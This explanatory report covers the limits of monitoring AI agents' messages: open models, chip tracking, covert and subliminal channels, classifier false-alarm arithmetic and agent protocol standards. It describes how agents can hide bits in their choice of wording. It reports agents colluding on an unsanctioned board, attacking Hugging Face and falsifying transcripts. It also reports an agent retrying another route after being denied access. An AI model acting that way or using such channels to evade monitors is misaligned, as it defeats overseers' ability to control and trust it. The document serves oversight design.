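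Suppose a law required every closed provider to enforce the protocol from 1 January 2027. If open models stayed three to seven months behind closed ones, then between April and August an operator could download a model without the protocol that was as capable as the closed models of 1 January. Operators satisfied with today's open models wouldn't have to wait. Withdrawing open models wouldn't help much, because copies already downloaded would keep working.

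Not everyone can run the strongest open models on their own hardware, though. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* summarises a September 2026 report by Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, which estimates the overall lag at about four months. That figure compares models running on large hosted systems. Kimi K3, a slightly older version of the leading model, takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla recommends running it on 64 or more AI chips. The best open model that fits on one server scores 10 points below the top of Mozilla's chart, and the best that fits on a single chip scores 23 points below. Most people who want to run the strongest open models will therefore have to rent machines, which makes the cloud host a possible enforcement point again.

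But an agent that orders pumps probably doesn't need one of the strongest models, and open models are already widely used. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, found that eight of the ten models that processed the most text in August on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests to hundreds of models, had open weights. However, the same article reports that closed providers took 96% of what customers paid for models on OpenRouter between May and September 2025. Rules at the providers' interfaces might therefore reach many of the agents that companies pay most to run, while missing a large number of cheap ones.

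### Rules built into AI chips

Even a downloaded model needs a processor, and a few companies make most of the fast AI chips, so chips look like a good place for rules that nobody can uninstall.

US legislation on chips has come quite far. The Chip Security Act would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification in advanced AI chips before export, according to the text in TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs* (May 2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill in March 2026 (Asianet Newsable, *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*). In early December, the last senator whose approval was needed agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, according to unnamed sources in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The current version would require either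 location tracking or inventory monitoring. Congress has not yet passed the defence bill, though it has passed one every year for half a century.

Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, belongs to an industry group that had called such tracking untested and possibly infeasible. On 30 November 2026 it nevertheless announced that specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to run its own tracking software, Fleet Intelligence. The software works roughly as follows:

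1. The cloud company installs an open-source program on its servers.
2. The program reads data about the chips, such as their identity and condition, and sends them to a service that Nvidia runs. It cannot change anything on the chips.
3. On Nvidia's two newest generations of chips, the hardware also signs evidence that it is genuine and that nobody has tampered with its configuration.
4. The cloud company can use the results to show US export officials which chips it has and where they are.

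Nvidia has also developed a way to estimate a chip's location from network delays, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Signals travel at no more than about 200 km per millisecond, so if a chip answers a server in Singapore after a round trip of *t* milliseconds, it is at most 100 × *t* km away. An answer after 3 ms places the chip within 300 km of Singapore. An answer after 60 ms gives very little information about its location, since the chip may be far away or the connection may be slow.

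The system covers more than 100,000 chips, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, but Nvidia has not announced any penalties for companies that don't comply. Before the new rule, participation was mostly voluntary, and Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every customer.

None of this shows an overseer what an agent writes. TecnoAndroid points out that knowing where a chip is doesn't even show who is using it. The chip multiplies large tables of numbers and can't distinguish a purchase offer from any other text, and another part of the machine usually handles the network connection. To enforce a message protocol, the chip would therefore need signed evidence that the model is running inside approved logging software, and would have to stop working without that evidence. Neither the bill nor Nvidia's software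 includes such a lock. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, notes that Nvidia can't use the software to disable a chip.

Nvidia argued in August 2025 that built-in kill switches create "single points of failure", and cited the Clipper chip as a precedent. The company has an obvious commercial interest, since foreign customers may avoid chips that another country can switch off, but the argument is still good. Anyone who stole the key to a universal kill switch could shut down hospitals and power stations along with the unregistered agents. The argument is weaker against attestation alone, where the chip produces evidence and other people decide how to respond.

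A lock would also take years to have much effect because existing chips would keep working without it. By then, a model that now needs a rack of special chips might fit on a laptop. Small models can already run on ordinary processors, and other countries could make chips that lack the lock.

### No fixed list of channels

Even an agent that uses the protocol for its formal messages may communicate in other ways. Suppose the buyer's purchasing agent writes "supplier slow to reply" in a spreadsheet, and the freight agent reads it and postpones the truck. The purchasing agent has passed on information that changed what the freight agent did, although neither sent a message.

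The table used by Anderson's reference monitor shows how common these channels are. Two agents have a channel wherever the table allows one to write to a file or device and the other to read it. If 20 agents can all read and write 50 shared files, each file connects 20 × 19 = 380 ordered pairs of sender and receiver, which makes 19,000 possible routes. Each additional shared file adds 380 more.

A company can use such a table to find and remove permissions that nobody needs. But the table lists only the places its designers thought of, and they can't show that it is complete. In 1973 the computer scientist Butler Lampson described covert channels, which carry information although nobody designed them to. People can be channels too, for example when an employee copies one agent's answer into a request to another.

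This also makes coverage hard to measure, because nobody knows how many messages the agents exchange in total. A company that reports 98% coverage can only mean 98% of the traffic on the channels it watches.

An incident in July 2026 shows how much can happen outside the channels a protocol covers. While OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills, some of them attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board. Agents had also falsified entries in roughly 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, all on a small scale.

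About 700 of these agents took part in the attack. OpenAI ran both the agents and the test and had tried to keep the agents apart, so few overseers will start from a better position. If OpenAI had required every agent to sign and log its official messages, the protocol would have recorded nothing from the board, because nobody had connected the board to it. Reconstructing the events afterwards was also difficult. METR's investigators estimate that they obtained just over 90% of the agents' activity on the board, but this was too much for them to read, so they left most of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

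An overseer inside one company has even less information when the agents belong to different companies. Chetan Arora, who works on cybersecurity at Monash University, told The Indian Express that no single company can then see all of the activity, because half of it is on someone else's system. The buyer's company could search its own shared files for stray messages, but not the supplier's.

### Could a network quarantine unregistered agents?

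Internet providers could in theory block every unregistered agent, wherever it runs and whatever model it uses, but only if they could recognise it. Hood (2026) writes in *Agent Transfer Protocol (AGTP)* that agents' web requests have the same structure as people's, so network operators can't tell them apart without looking inside the applications. For example, an agent booking a flight uses the same kind of connection to the same website as a person would.

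Hood proposes a separate protocol for agents, AGTP, with its own type of web address and its own port, the number that tells a computer which service a connection is for. AGTP could carry messages in formats such as MCP and A2A. A network could recognise AGTP traffic from the port number alone, even though the contents are encrypted. The proposal is an informational draft by one author, who may have patent claims on parts of it, and it was due to expire on 27 November 2026. AGTP would help operators manage the agents that use it, but an agent that kept using the ordinary web would be no easier to recognise than it is now.

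A network would have to guess which connections come from unregistered agents, using clues such as speed and timing. An example with invented numbers shows why even a good guess causes trouble. Suppose a provider carries 10 million connections a day, of which 100,000 come from unregistered agents and the rest from people. Its detector flags 95% of the agents' connections and, by mistake, 1% of the people's.

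| | Connections | Blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Unregistered agents | 100,000 | 95,000 |
| People | 9,900,000 | 99,000 |

More than half of the blocked connections belong to people. To reduce that share to 1%, the detector would have to misclassify no more than about one person in 10,000 as an agent, and stay that accurate as agents got better at using websites the way people do.

A wrongly blocked person might be unable to pay the rent or reach a doctor. Blocking often affects other people too, because a household usually shares one internet address, and mobile networks may put hundreds of customers behind one. A provider that blocked one agent's address could cut off everyone who shares it. AIGA's quarantine list removes the need to guess about registered agents, but it can't include an agent that nobody has identified.

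Providers could also ask everyone to prove that they are human before they connect. This would reduce mistakes, but people could no longer use the internet anonymously. Even a perfect proof wouldn't settle every case. For example, if a browser assistant fills in an order form and a person clicks "send", the request comes from both of them.

For these reasons, quarantine across the whole internet seems a bad idea unless someone has already identified a particular agent as dangerous. The provider then doesn't have to guess what to block, and it is much easier to decide to block one server that is attacking a hospital than to block everything that looks somewhat automated.

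### Services that refuse agents without credentials

Most agents outside the protocol can do little harm, or good, without a service such as a bank, a supplier or a freight company. These services can refuse any request that arrives without valid credentials, as SAGA does when an agent matches no rule in the contact policy, so they don't have to detect unregistered agents.

The supplier's ordering system could require a registered identity, a signature and a log receipt for every offer. This would work whether the buyer used a closed model or a downloaded one, in a data centre or on an office computer, because the supplier would check only the credentials. An agent without them could still write "500 pumps at $40", but the supplier would not fill the order. Mistakes would also cause less disruption than under network quarantine. A company whose credentials had expired would be unable to order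 from one supplier for an hour, but would keep its internet connection.

This works best where a service already expects to know its customers. A bank can ask for a credential before every transfer, but a newspaper that wants strangers to read its website can't easily do so. Many companies also run a website for people as well as an interface for agents. If the supplier's website takes orders from anyone, an unregistered agent can order there, and the supplier again has to guess who is ordering. The supplier can prevent this by requiring a login on the website too, but it will lose some customers.

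Services also control access only to what they provide. Two unregistered agents can still exchange plans over a private server, where no bank or supplier can refuse them. An overseer would not notice them until one of them tried to buy something, at the earliest.

### Blocking by default inside one organisation

Within its own network, a company can go further. Many networks let a program connect to any address that isn't on a blocklist. Default-deny networking reverses this, so that the firewall drops every connection except those on a list of permitted ones. For the buyer's company, the set-up might look like this:

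1. It moves its agents to a separate part of the network, where the only way out leads through the gateway.
2. The gateway forwards messages only if they use the protocol and go to an approved recipient.
3. Each agent gets its own storage, and the company approves every shared file or database individually.
4. The firewall logs every connection it refuses.

Suppose a company's agents exchange 10,000 messages a day that it knows about: 6,000 through the protocol, 3,000 over other connections and 1,000 through shared files. The protocol then covers 60% of known messages. The company now uses a firewall to close the other connections. If half of the 3,000 messages move to the gateway and the agents manage without the rest, the protocol carries 7,500 of 8,500 messages, or 88%. Replacing the shared files with messages through the gateway would bring the figure close to 100%. The firewall doesn't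 need to identify agents, because it treats every program on the agents' part of the network the same way. It also blocks network routes that the company never thought of, unless they use a permitted connection.

The log of refusals is useful in itself. Arora describes an OpenAI agent that was asked to summarise public data on medical spending and tried another route when an Australian government website denied it access. He thinks monitoring systems should treat that pattern as a red flag, "not routine background noise". Default-deny networking logs both attempts, whereas on an open network the second may look like any other connection.

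The main drawback is inconvenience. If the purchasing agent finds 20 new suppliers a day and an employee needs ten minutes to check each one, the checks take more than three hours. Employees will want broader permissions to save time, but every service that two agents may both use gives one another place to leave messages for the other. The July incident happened even though OpenAI had also meant to isolate its agents. A company therefore has to keep the list short, review it regularly, and give agents access to a shared service only when their task requires it.

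Default-deny networking can raise coverage more than any other measure available to a single company, and the company can start without a new law, a new chip or its suppliers' consent. But default-deny networking controls only where messages go, so it doesn't stop an agent from hiding something inside an ordinary-looking offer to an approved supplier.

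## Understanding the messages that are captured

Suppose the buyer's company has closed every other route, so all its agents' messages pass through the gateway, each with a valid signature, a log entry and readable text. The overseer still has to work out what the messages are for, and the signatures and log can't help much with that.

### Harmless messages that add up to harm

Suppose it is illegal to export pumps to a certain country. One agent orders 500 pumps. A second asks for the price of shipping them to a port in a neighboring country, and a third rents a warehouse at the port. Two weeks later, a fourth books trucks across the border. Each message would pass any sensible check on its own, and only someone who reads all four together can see where the pumps are going.

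The overseer can't check every combination of messages, since a thousand messages contain 499,500 pairs and about 166 million sets of three. It has to group the messages first, for example by order number or by the person who started the task. This grouping fails when a plan spans two orders or two people.

The meaning of a message can also depend on something stored elsewhere. An overseer who reads "Go ahead as we agreed" can't understand it without the agreement, which the agent may have saved in its memory a month earlier. Even if a recorder captured the agreement when the agent saved it, the overseer has to find it among thousands of other notes.

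AI companies have faced a small version of this problem when screening conversations. Anthropic used to check its Claude models' answers with a classifier that didn't see the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a replacement that reads the question and answer together, which was harder to fool but cost about 50% more to run. Longer texts are even harder to screen. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) found that cheap classifiers trained on short texts did badly on long ones, and that training them on long texts cost more than ten times as much.

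Agents that work together for months may develop a shorthand, as colleagues do, without intending to hide anything. After fifty orders, "same again, B terms" might be the quickest way to place the next one. The overseer can ask an agent what "B terms" means, but it then has to rely on the agent's own answer.

The volume of messages is also a problem. At one minute per message, reading a billion messages a day would take about two million full-time readers, so software has to do the first reading.

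### A billion messages, a hundred of them harmful

Suppose agents send a billion messages a day, of which 100 are harmful. A classifier catches 99% of the harmful messages and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. It raises 99 true alarms and about a million false ones, so only about one alarm in 10,000 is real.

The general formula is

share of alarms that are real = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

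where *p* is the share of messages that are harmful, *d* the share of those that the classifier catches, and *f* the share of harmless messages that it flags. Here *p* is one in ten million, so the false alarms swamp everything else. A classifier that caught every harmful message would add just one true alarm. For half of the alarms to be real, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one harmless message in ten million, which is 10,000 times better than in the example.

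The usual remedy is a second, more careful classifier that examines only the messages the first one flagged. Suppose it recognises 95% of the harmful messages it receives and wrongly confirms 1% of the harmless ones. People then spend five minutes reviewing each message it confirms. The costs below assume 500 tokens per message, $0.10 per million tokens for the fast classifier, $10 per million for the careful one, and $200 per reviewer per day.

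| Screening | Alarms for people | Real ones | Share real | Reviewers | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast classifier only | 1,000,099 | 99 | 1 in 10,100 | 10,400 | $2.1 million |
| Second classifier, wrongly confirms 1% | 10,094 | 94 | 1 in 107 | 105 | $76,000 |
| Second classifier, wrongly confirms 10% | 100,094 | 94 | 1 in 1,065 | 1,040 | $264,000 |

The second stage adds $5,000 a day in computing costs and saves about $2 million in reviewers' pay. Running the careful classifier on every message would cost $5 million a day.

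But the second stage also misses five harmful messages that the first caught, and it can't recover the one the first missed. The last row may be closer to reality than the one above it, because the careful classifier receives the million harmless messages that look most suspicious. An error rate measured on ordinary messages would be too low for these.

The second stage also changes the reviewer's job. With the fast classifier alone, someone who handled 96 alarms a day would see a real one about every 105 working days, and would probably be dismissing alarms out of habit by then. With the better of the two second classifiers, they would see a real one nearly every day. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) report in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* that cybersecurity analysts already face thousands of alerts a day and routinely miss critical ones, and that 71% of those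 in security operations centres experience burnout. They add that judging an agent's conduct takes expertise in its field. Someone who reviews a bank's agents, for example, has to distinguish a defensible judgement about a client from a discriminatory one, and five minutes may not be enough.

All these figures apply only if the harmful messages resemble those used to test the classifier. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to them.

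### What screening costs in practice

Anthropic's first production classifiers for dangerous weapons information added 23% to the compute needed to run the model and refused 0.38% of real traffic, according to Cunningham and colleagues. To reduce the added compute, they first put a classifier that uses about one-third as much compute in front of the main one, and passed on only about 10% of the traffic. Together, the two classifiers use about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the compute of running the main one on all the traffic. The rest of the reduction came later, from newer models and better engineering.

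The researchers then replaced the first classifier with a probe, a very small classifier that uses numbers the model has already computed while writing its answer. The final system needs one-fortieth as much computation as the classifier that reads question and answer together, and it flagged 0.05% of real traffic in a trial. Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system adds about 1% to computation. These figures are consistent, since increasing 23% by half gives about 35%, and one-fortieth of that is just under 1%.

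Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind found similar results. They estimate that having a comparably capable model read everything could double the cost of running the monitored model. A probe that passed only its uncertain cases to a language model did slightly better than the language model alone, at about one-fiftieth of the cost.

Some screening takes more computing. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* reports that in some launches, up to 16% of all computing went to a model that reasons about safety. OpenAI has also added monitoring for misaligned behaviour whenever customers use its Astra model with tools. *Exstill* (2026), which surveys the screening at three AI companies, describes the computing this monitoring requires as significant.

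Monitoring by an outside overseer would probably add more overhead than Anthropic's 1%. The company that runs a model can use a probe, which reads the model's internal activations. A gateway between two companies has access only to the text, so it must run a separate classifier on it.

The low rate of false alarms may not carry over either. Anthropic's system looks for a few kinds of weapons information. An overseer who also wants to detect fraud, price-fixing and violations of export bans needs more classifiers, and each brings its own false alarms. At a billion messages a day, even a 0.05% rate means 500,000 false alarms daily. When a chatbot wrongly refuses a message, the user can rephrase it, but a refused message between agents may be an order that a factory is waiting for.

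### Logging less, or watching some agents more

Srikumar and Nguyen argue that recording everything would be impractical for a bank whose agents check new clients' identities and credit histories. The bank would have to keep and process every model call, reasoning step and tool call, and other companies would hold parts of the record without sharing them.

Saving 200 kB of context with each of an agent's 1,000 daily messages would raise the storage cost from the 4 cents per agent per month estimated for AIGA's log to around $1.50. Most banks could afford that, so storage alone is probably not the obstacle. However, human or automated reviewers would then have to read about a hundred times as much text.

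Srikumar and Nguyen recommend that companies log selectively and monitor high-stakes agents more heavily. They cite a precedent from network security, where engineers began to record perhaps one packet in 1,000. Random sampling works well for measuring traffic but badly for finding rare events. If the overseer in the example read one message in 1,000, it would have less than a 10% chance of seeing any of the day's 100 harmful messages.

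Concentrating on risky agents works better because harmful messages make up a larger share of what they send. Suppose 1% of the messages come from agents that can make payments or run code, and these include 90 of the 100 harmful ones. Run on only those messages, the fast classifier alone would raise about 10,000 false alarms and 89 true ones, or one real alarm in 113. The overseer would miss the other ten harmful messages, and might also miss the innocent-looking parts of a plan that low-risk agents carried out. The risky group is also growing. Srikumar and Nguyen report that between November 2024 and February 2026, tools for taking actions, such as editing files or making payments, rose from 27% to 65% of the tools agents use.

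### What no reader can rule out

More reviewers and better classifiers can reduce all these problems, but computer scientists have known for half a century of a limit that applies even to a perfect reader with unlimited time.

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considers a customer who gives confidential data to somebody else's program and wants to be sure that the program can't pass the data to its owner. If the program can remember anything between customers, it can keep the data until the owner asks for them, so Lampson concludes that a confined program must have no memory. Many agents would fail this first requirement because they keep memory between tasks.

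His more awkward example is the bill, in which the program may encode some of the data. The customer can't block it because the owner has to receive a copy. Lampson estimates that suitably restricting the bill's form can reduce the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Reducing it to zero takes stronger measures. Forbidding the program to call any other program would be sufficient, but Lampson calls this rule "quite impractical", and it would prevent an agent from ordering pumps.

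In 1984 Gustavus Simmons, of Sandia National Laboratories, described the same difficulty from the reader's side. Two prisoners who want to plan an escape can communicate only through messages that the warden's men carry. The warden insists on being able to read every message, and the prisoners insist on being able to check that he hasn't forged any. Simmons showed that the prisoners may still be able to communicate secretly in messages that the warden reads in full. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* explains that the data used to authenticate a message can carry some of the hidden bits. A protocol that signs everything may therefore create slightly more room for hidden messages.

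The size of that space depends on how much choice the sender has. If *k* wordings of a message are equally acceptable, the choice among them can carry up to

log₂ *k* bits

that a reader cannot rule out. Suppose the buyer's agent could write its offer in eight ways, all of them polite, correct and within the spending limit. Its choice could then carry up to three bits, because log₂ 8 = 3. With 1,024 acceptable wordings, the maximum is ten bits.

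This is an upper limit on what might be hidden, and it gives no reason to think that a particular agent is hiding anything. Closer reading doesn't lower it, because all *k* wordings are acceptable by assumption. A proof that an approved classifier had passed the message wouldn't lower it either. *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* (Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues, 2026), a theoretical paper, extends this limit to AI agents.

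### How much leakage the Pentagon would accept

Lampson suggested that a customer who could tolerate some leakage might save money by limiting its rate instead of preventing it. The US Defense Department took the same view in its 1985 criteria for secure computers. It considered hidden channels fast if they carried more than 100 bits per second, because many computer terminals then ran at about that speed. It found channels below one bit per second acceptable in most settings.

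A guide in *The Rainbow Books*, the US government's series on computer security, sets out the policy in more detail. Designers should eliminate channels faster than 0.1 bits per second where they can, and limit the remaining ones to one bit per second. They should be able to audit any that still exceed 0.1 bits per second, and can ignore the rest.

The guide also criticises these numbers, because the harm depends on what leaks. In one of its examples, a computer processes up to 10,000 satellite images of crops, each about two million bits. A channel of 10,000 bits per second, a hundred times the speed that the Department called high, would take about 200 seconds to leak one image. After an hour it would have leaked less than 0.2% of the collection, which the guide treats as negligible. The other example is a 64-bit encryption key that stays in use for eight hours. A channel of 0.1 bits per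 second would leak it in under 11 minutes. To prevent the whole key from leaking while it is in use, the limit would have to be about 0.002 bits per second.

An agent that sends 1,000 messages a day with up to ten hidden bits in each could leak 10,000 bits a day, or about 0.12 bits per second. The Department's criteria would have tolerated that rate if somebody could audit the leak. Leaking one satellite image at that rate would take months, but a modern 256-bit key would fit into 26 messages, which is another reason to keep keys away from the model.

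According to the guide, an auditor often can't tell the use of a hidden channel from innocent activity, and generally can't learn what leaked, because the sender may have encrypted it first.

### Leaving agents less to choose

The limit depends on the number of acceptable wordings, so a company can lower it by accepting fewer. The most thorough way is to replace free text with a fixed form. The buyer's agent would fill in a product code, a quantity, a price and a delivery date. The gateway would reject anything else and always put the fields in the same order.

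The agent still has some choice in the entries. If any price from $39.50 to $40.50 is reasonable, it can choose among 101 prices in whole cents, which can encode up to 6.7 bits. Rounding to whole dollars leaves only $40. Lampson proposed something similar for his bill, where the vendor publishes its pricing rules and the customer works out the amount. He compared this to the purchase orders that companies already use.

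Pandey and colleagues prove a limit on how much an agent can leak through a fixed form when the task has one right answer, such as which department should handle a report. If the form has room only for that answer, honest and dishonest agents write the same thing whenever they are right, so an agent can leak information only by making mistakes. For a private yes-or-no fact that is equally likely to be true or false whatever the right answer is, the leak per message, in bits, is at most twice the error rate. An agent that is wrong 1% of the time could leak at most 0.02 bits per message, even if it shared a secret key with the receiver.

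Forms also make more of the overseer's rules exact, so software can check them without a classifier. But someone has to design the forms, and they can hold only what the designer expected. The supplier's agent would need a field to report that 30 of the pumps have cracked casings, for example. An "other" box would allow free text again, though the company could have a person review those few messages.

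A less drastic option is to limit the agents' vocabulary. If agents may choose from 20 standard phrases, such as "price too high" or "delivery delayed", each phrase carries at most 4.3 bits, and the overseer knows what each one is supposed to mean. This also prevents most private shorthand. But it makes the agents worse at negotiating, because the supplier can't explain why the delivery is late or suggest a solution that isn't on the list.

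Companies that want to keep free text can have a separate, neutral model at the gateway rephrase each message, so that the receiver gets the meaning but not the original wording. Postal censors used to do this by hand. One of them changed "father is dead" in a telegram to "father is deceased", and the recipient wrote back to ask whether father was dead or deceased.

Rewriting a message removes only information hidden in its wording. If several prices or dates would be acceptable, the sender can still hide information in which one it chooses, because an accurate paraphrase preserves that choice. Rewriting also requires another model call for every message, and the rewriter may make mistakes, such as turning "delivery by 1 March" into "delivery on 1 March". The sender's signature no longer matches the new text, so the gateway would have to sign its own version and keep the original, and the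 supplier would have to trust the gateway to report the buyer's offer accurately.

Limits on the number of messages can be combined with any of these measures. If an agent may send 20 messages during the life of a 256-bit key, and each can carry at most ten hidden bits, the total of 200 bits is too few to carry the whole key. MAGIQ's hash chains could enforce such a limit as long as one of the two agents is honest. Fewer messages also mean fewer false alarms. However, an honest negotiation that needs a 21st message would have to wait for a person, and a company that runs many agents has to count the messages from all the agents that know the same secret.

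All these measures restrict agents in advance, so they work best against problems that somebody has foreseen. Srikumar and Nguyen make this point when arguing for monitoring, which can also catch failures that nobody predicted.

The overseer can judge what agents do as well as what they write. In the export example, a check on the destination of every shipment could have stopped the trucks at the border, whatever the four agents wrote to each other. The check would work even if they had planned on a channel that nobody recorded. Actions are also much rarer than messages. If each of a million agents took five consequential actions a day, a check that wrongly flagged 0.1% of them would raise 5,000 false alarms instead of a million.

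Checks on actions help only when the harm requires an action that the overseer can observe. If an agent leaks a trade secret, the message is the harmful act, and whatever follows happens inside another company. Checks on actions also come late. By the time the trucks reach the border, the company has already paid for the pumps. Holding every shipment for approval will also delay the legal ones.

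## Getting everyone to adopt the same protocol

The buyer's company can impose forms, gateways and shipment checks on its own agents, but it can't make the supplier sign and log its replies. If only one side uses the protocol, an auditor gets only that side's account.

Companies also have little reason to go first. Suppose joining the protocol costs a company $20,000 a year, and each trading partner that has also joined saves it $500 a year in disputes and audits. The company gains only once more than 40 partners have joined, and those partners have the same reason to wait. Adoption can still start if the protocol is useful to a company before any of its partners join, or if somebody powerful makes joining a condition of doing business.

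### The show of hands in Vienna

On 23 July 2026, the IETF held a session in Vienna on whether to form a working group, called agentproto, for communication between AI agents. The IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026), still a draft, include these shows of hands:

| Question | Yes | No | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the need for interoperability clear? | 155 | 30 | 8 |
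| Is the IETF the right place? | 158 | 30 | 14 |
| Is the initial scope correct? | 38 | 124 | 40 |
| Should a working group form with this charter? | 154 | 51 | 5 |
| Would you write or review drafts? | 137 | 17 | 40 |
| Would you implement the protocols? | 42 | 28 | 40 |

Three-quarters of those who took a side wanted a working group "with this charter", although a similar majority had rejected the charter's scope. Most of them probably wanted a group and expected to rewrite the charter. The last row of the table is less encouraging, because a protocol spreads only when companies build it into their products.

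The proposal would have added a layer between message formats such as MCP and A2A and the connections that carry them, to keep track of long conversations that mix text, sound and video. A framework document would have explained how this layer fits with other groups' work on identity, permissions and discovery. Although the proposal was not for an oversight system, several of the objections to it still matter for oversight.

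Participants disagreed about what an agent is. Mike Blanche found the term very unclear, and Muhammad Jadoon asked whether the group could define it before defining the problems. Brian Trammell described agents as just programs communicating with each other, with connections that change unusually often. A message format doesn't need a definition of an agent, because any program may use it, but a law requiring all agents to use the format would, since a company could otherwise escape it by calling its purchasing agent a script.

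Permissions that cross a trust boundary, such as the line between the buyer's systems and the supplier's, caused more worry. Stephen Farrell said that the authorisation data that agents would have to pass along is very complicated, and that nobody has demonstrated a safe way to handle it. He suggested waiting until somebody does. Pamela Dingle added that sessions are easy to start but hard to revoke, especially if the agent is no longer available.

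Naveed Ihsanullah asked who would keep track of an agent's owner, and the minutes record no direct answer. The charter gave auditability as a reason for the work, but sessions end and credentials expire. The charter left identity to two other IETF groups, WIMSE and OAuth, whose credentials identify a running program rather than a lasting owner. Without a lasting record of the owner, an auditor could not find the person responsible for a year-old offer.

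The charter also excluded "AI agent behavioral security". Altanai Bisht objected that the protocol could at least carry audit signals to help applications detect misuse, such as fake calls. The exclusion is understandable, because nobody can tell from a message's format whether an offer is honest. But a format could have a standard field for warnings, which would be much easier to add now than after thousands of companies have built their software.

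### What happened after July

The IETF creates a working group only after the organisers confirm consensus on a mailing list and a steering group approves the charter, so a show of hands isn't enough. The meeting ended with plans to revise the charter and a promise of a new mailing list, but *IETF Bets on Agent Interoperability* (Hayes, 2026) reported that the group "was chartered with strong consensus". The byline calls Hayes a "Forkast mind", so an AI program probably wrote the article.

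DAWN, a related proposal on how agents find each other, had reached the steering group by the end of August. The ballot in the IETF's *Discovery of Agents With Names* (2026) shows that one member, Roman Danyliw, was blocking it from going out for review because he found its scope unclear. It otherwise had enough support to proceed. DAWN also leaves stable identifiers for agents to others. A comment on the ballot notes that WIMSE was adopting the draft by Kasselman and colleagues, which still leaves the ownership gap that Ihsanullah raised.

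The IETF scheduled a session called AUDIT for its next meeting, in San Francisco in November. The agenda covered the difference between logging and auditing, three use cases and a draft charter, and it excluded presentations of particular solutions. It also listed agentproto as related work, but that doesn't establish that agentproto had a charter by then. The agenda shows that some IETF participants now treat auditing as a subject of its own, though it can't show what the session decided.

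### Many protocols for different jobs

The IETF also has no authority over the protocols that companies already use. Its slides for the Vienna session acknowledged about MCP and A2A that "we cannot direct it". These two are part of a growing collection:

| Job | Protocol | Who started it |
|---|---|---|
| Connect an agent to tools and data | MCP | Anthropic |
| Let agents give each other tasks | A2A | Google |
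| Find tools and agents | Agentic Resource Discovery | Authors from Microsoft, Google and Hugging Face |
| Let a customer's agent identify itself to a company and get access | Personal Agent Protocol | Meta and Sierra |
| Shop, from product search to checkout | Universal Commerce Protocol | Google |
| Buy something through an AI assistant | Agentic Commerce Protocol | OpenAI and Stripe |
| Show that a person authorised a payment | Agent Payments Protocol | Google |

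The Personal Agent Protocol shows how these can fit together. Meta and Sierra, which makes customer-service agents, announced it in October 2026. As The Paypers explains, a customer's agent starts at the company's website and finds out what the company offers. It can ask about stock as a guest, but to change an order it needs the customer to sign in and choose whether it may only read the account or also make changes. The company then decides whether the agent continues through ordinary web pages, an MCP connection or a conversation with the company's own agent, so much of the work happens outside the protocol.

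Version 1.0 followed on 13 November. According to Fullstory's *Agent Identification Is a Stopgap. Agent Experience Is the Work*, Meta has turned the protocol on for everyone who uses its Muse agent, and Shopify has enabled it for every merchant on its platform. Fullstory sells website analytics and isn't a neutral observer, but if this is right, two companies gave the protocol a large base of users and merchants within weeks, without merchants having to decide anything.

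Companies had also just seen that a business can block agents that don't identify themselves without needing a standard or a new law. Maynard, who works for the security company Akamai, reports in *Silent Agents Are Already on Your Site* that Amazon cut Muse off from its store on 20 September, complaining that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' credentials. JPMorgan blocked outside agents from customer accounts on 13 October, and several other banks imposed similar restrictions that week.

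The simplest reason to support several protocols is that they do different jobs. AI Central's *Protocols in Production* (2026) gives the example of a support agent that looks up a customer's history through MCP, then hands the case to a billing agent through A2A. In *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (2026), Flanagan, who follows standards work professionally, reports finding less duplication than she expected between the IETF and the web standards body W3C.

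Where protocols do overlap, supporting both protects a company if one loses out. Stripe helped start OpenAI's commerce protocol and is also a partner in Meta's. If Stripe had chosen one and the other had won, it would have lost payments to a competitor. Writing a second connector costs little by comparison. Companies can also gain influence. Branscombe (2026), in *The protocol proliferation problem*, points out that whoever controls how agents find services can affect which services they find. David Mooter, an analyst she interviewed, calls the situation a "land grab".

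Agent protocols have consolidated somewhat. IBM's Agent Communication Protocol merged into A2A in 2025, and in August 2026 Google moved A2A to the foundation that already hosted MCP, as Under30CEO's *AI Agent Interoperability Gets a Neutral Home at Last* (2026) reports. But A2A and MCP are still separate protocols. Santosh Pallagatti asked in Vienna what would motivate their communities to rebuild on a new IETF layer when their own protocols already work at scale. An oversight protocol that required them to replace their message formats would raise the same question.

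### One audit layer for many formats

An oversight protocol might not need to replace them. The buyer's agent could check its stock through MCP, send the offer through A2A and pay through a payment protocol, while a common audit layer recorded all three steps. Each entry would contain

1. the sender, the recipient and the company answerable for each,
2. the time and an identifier for the task,
3. the name and version of the message format,
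4. a hash of the message, with a random number added before hashing,
5. the sender's signature on all of this.

The log could store these entries without parsing them, because a hash of an A2A offer has the same format as a hash of a payment. At the Vienna session, Artur Hecker suggested something similar for the proposed session layer. He thought the most anyone should attempt might be general information plus pointers to blocks the protocol doesn't interpret.

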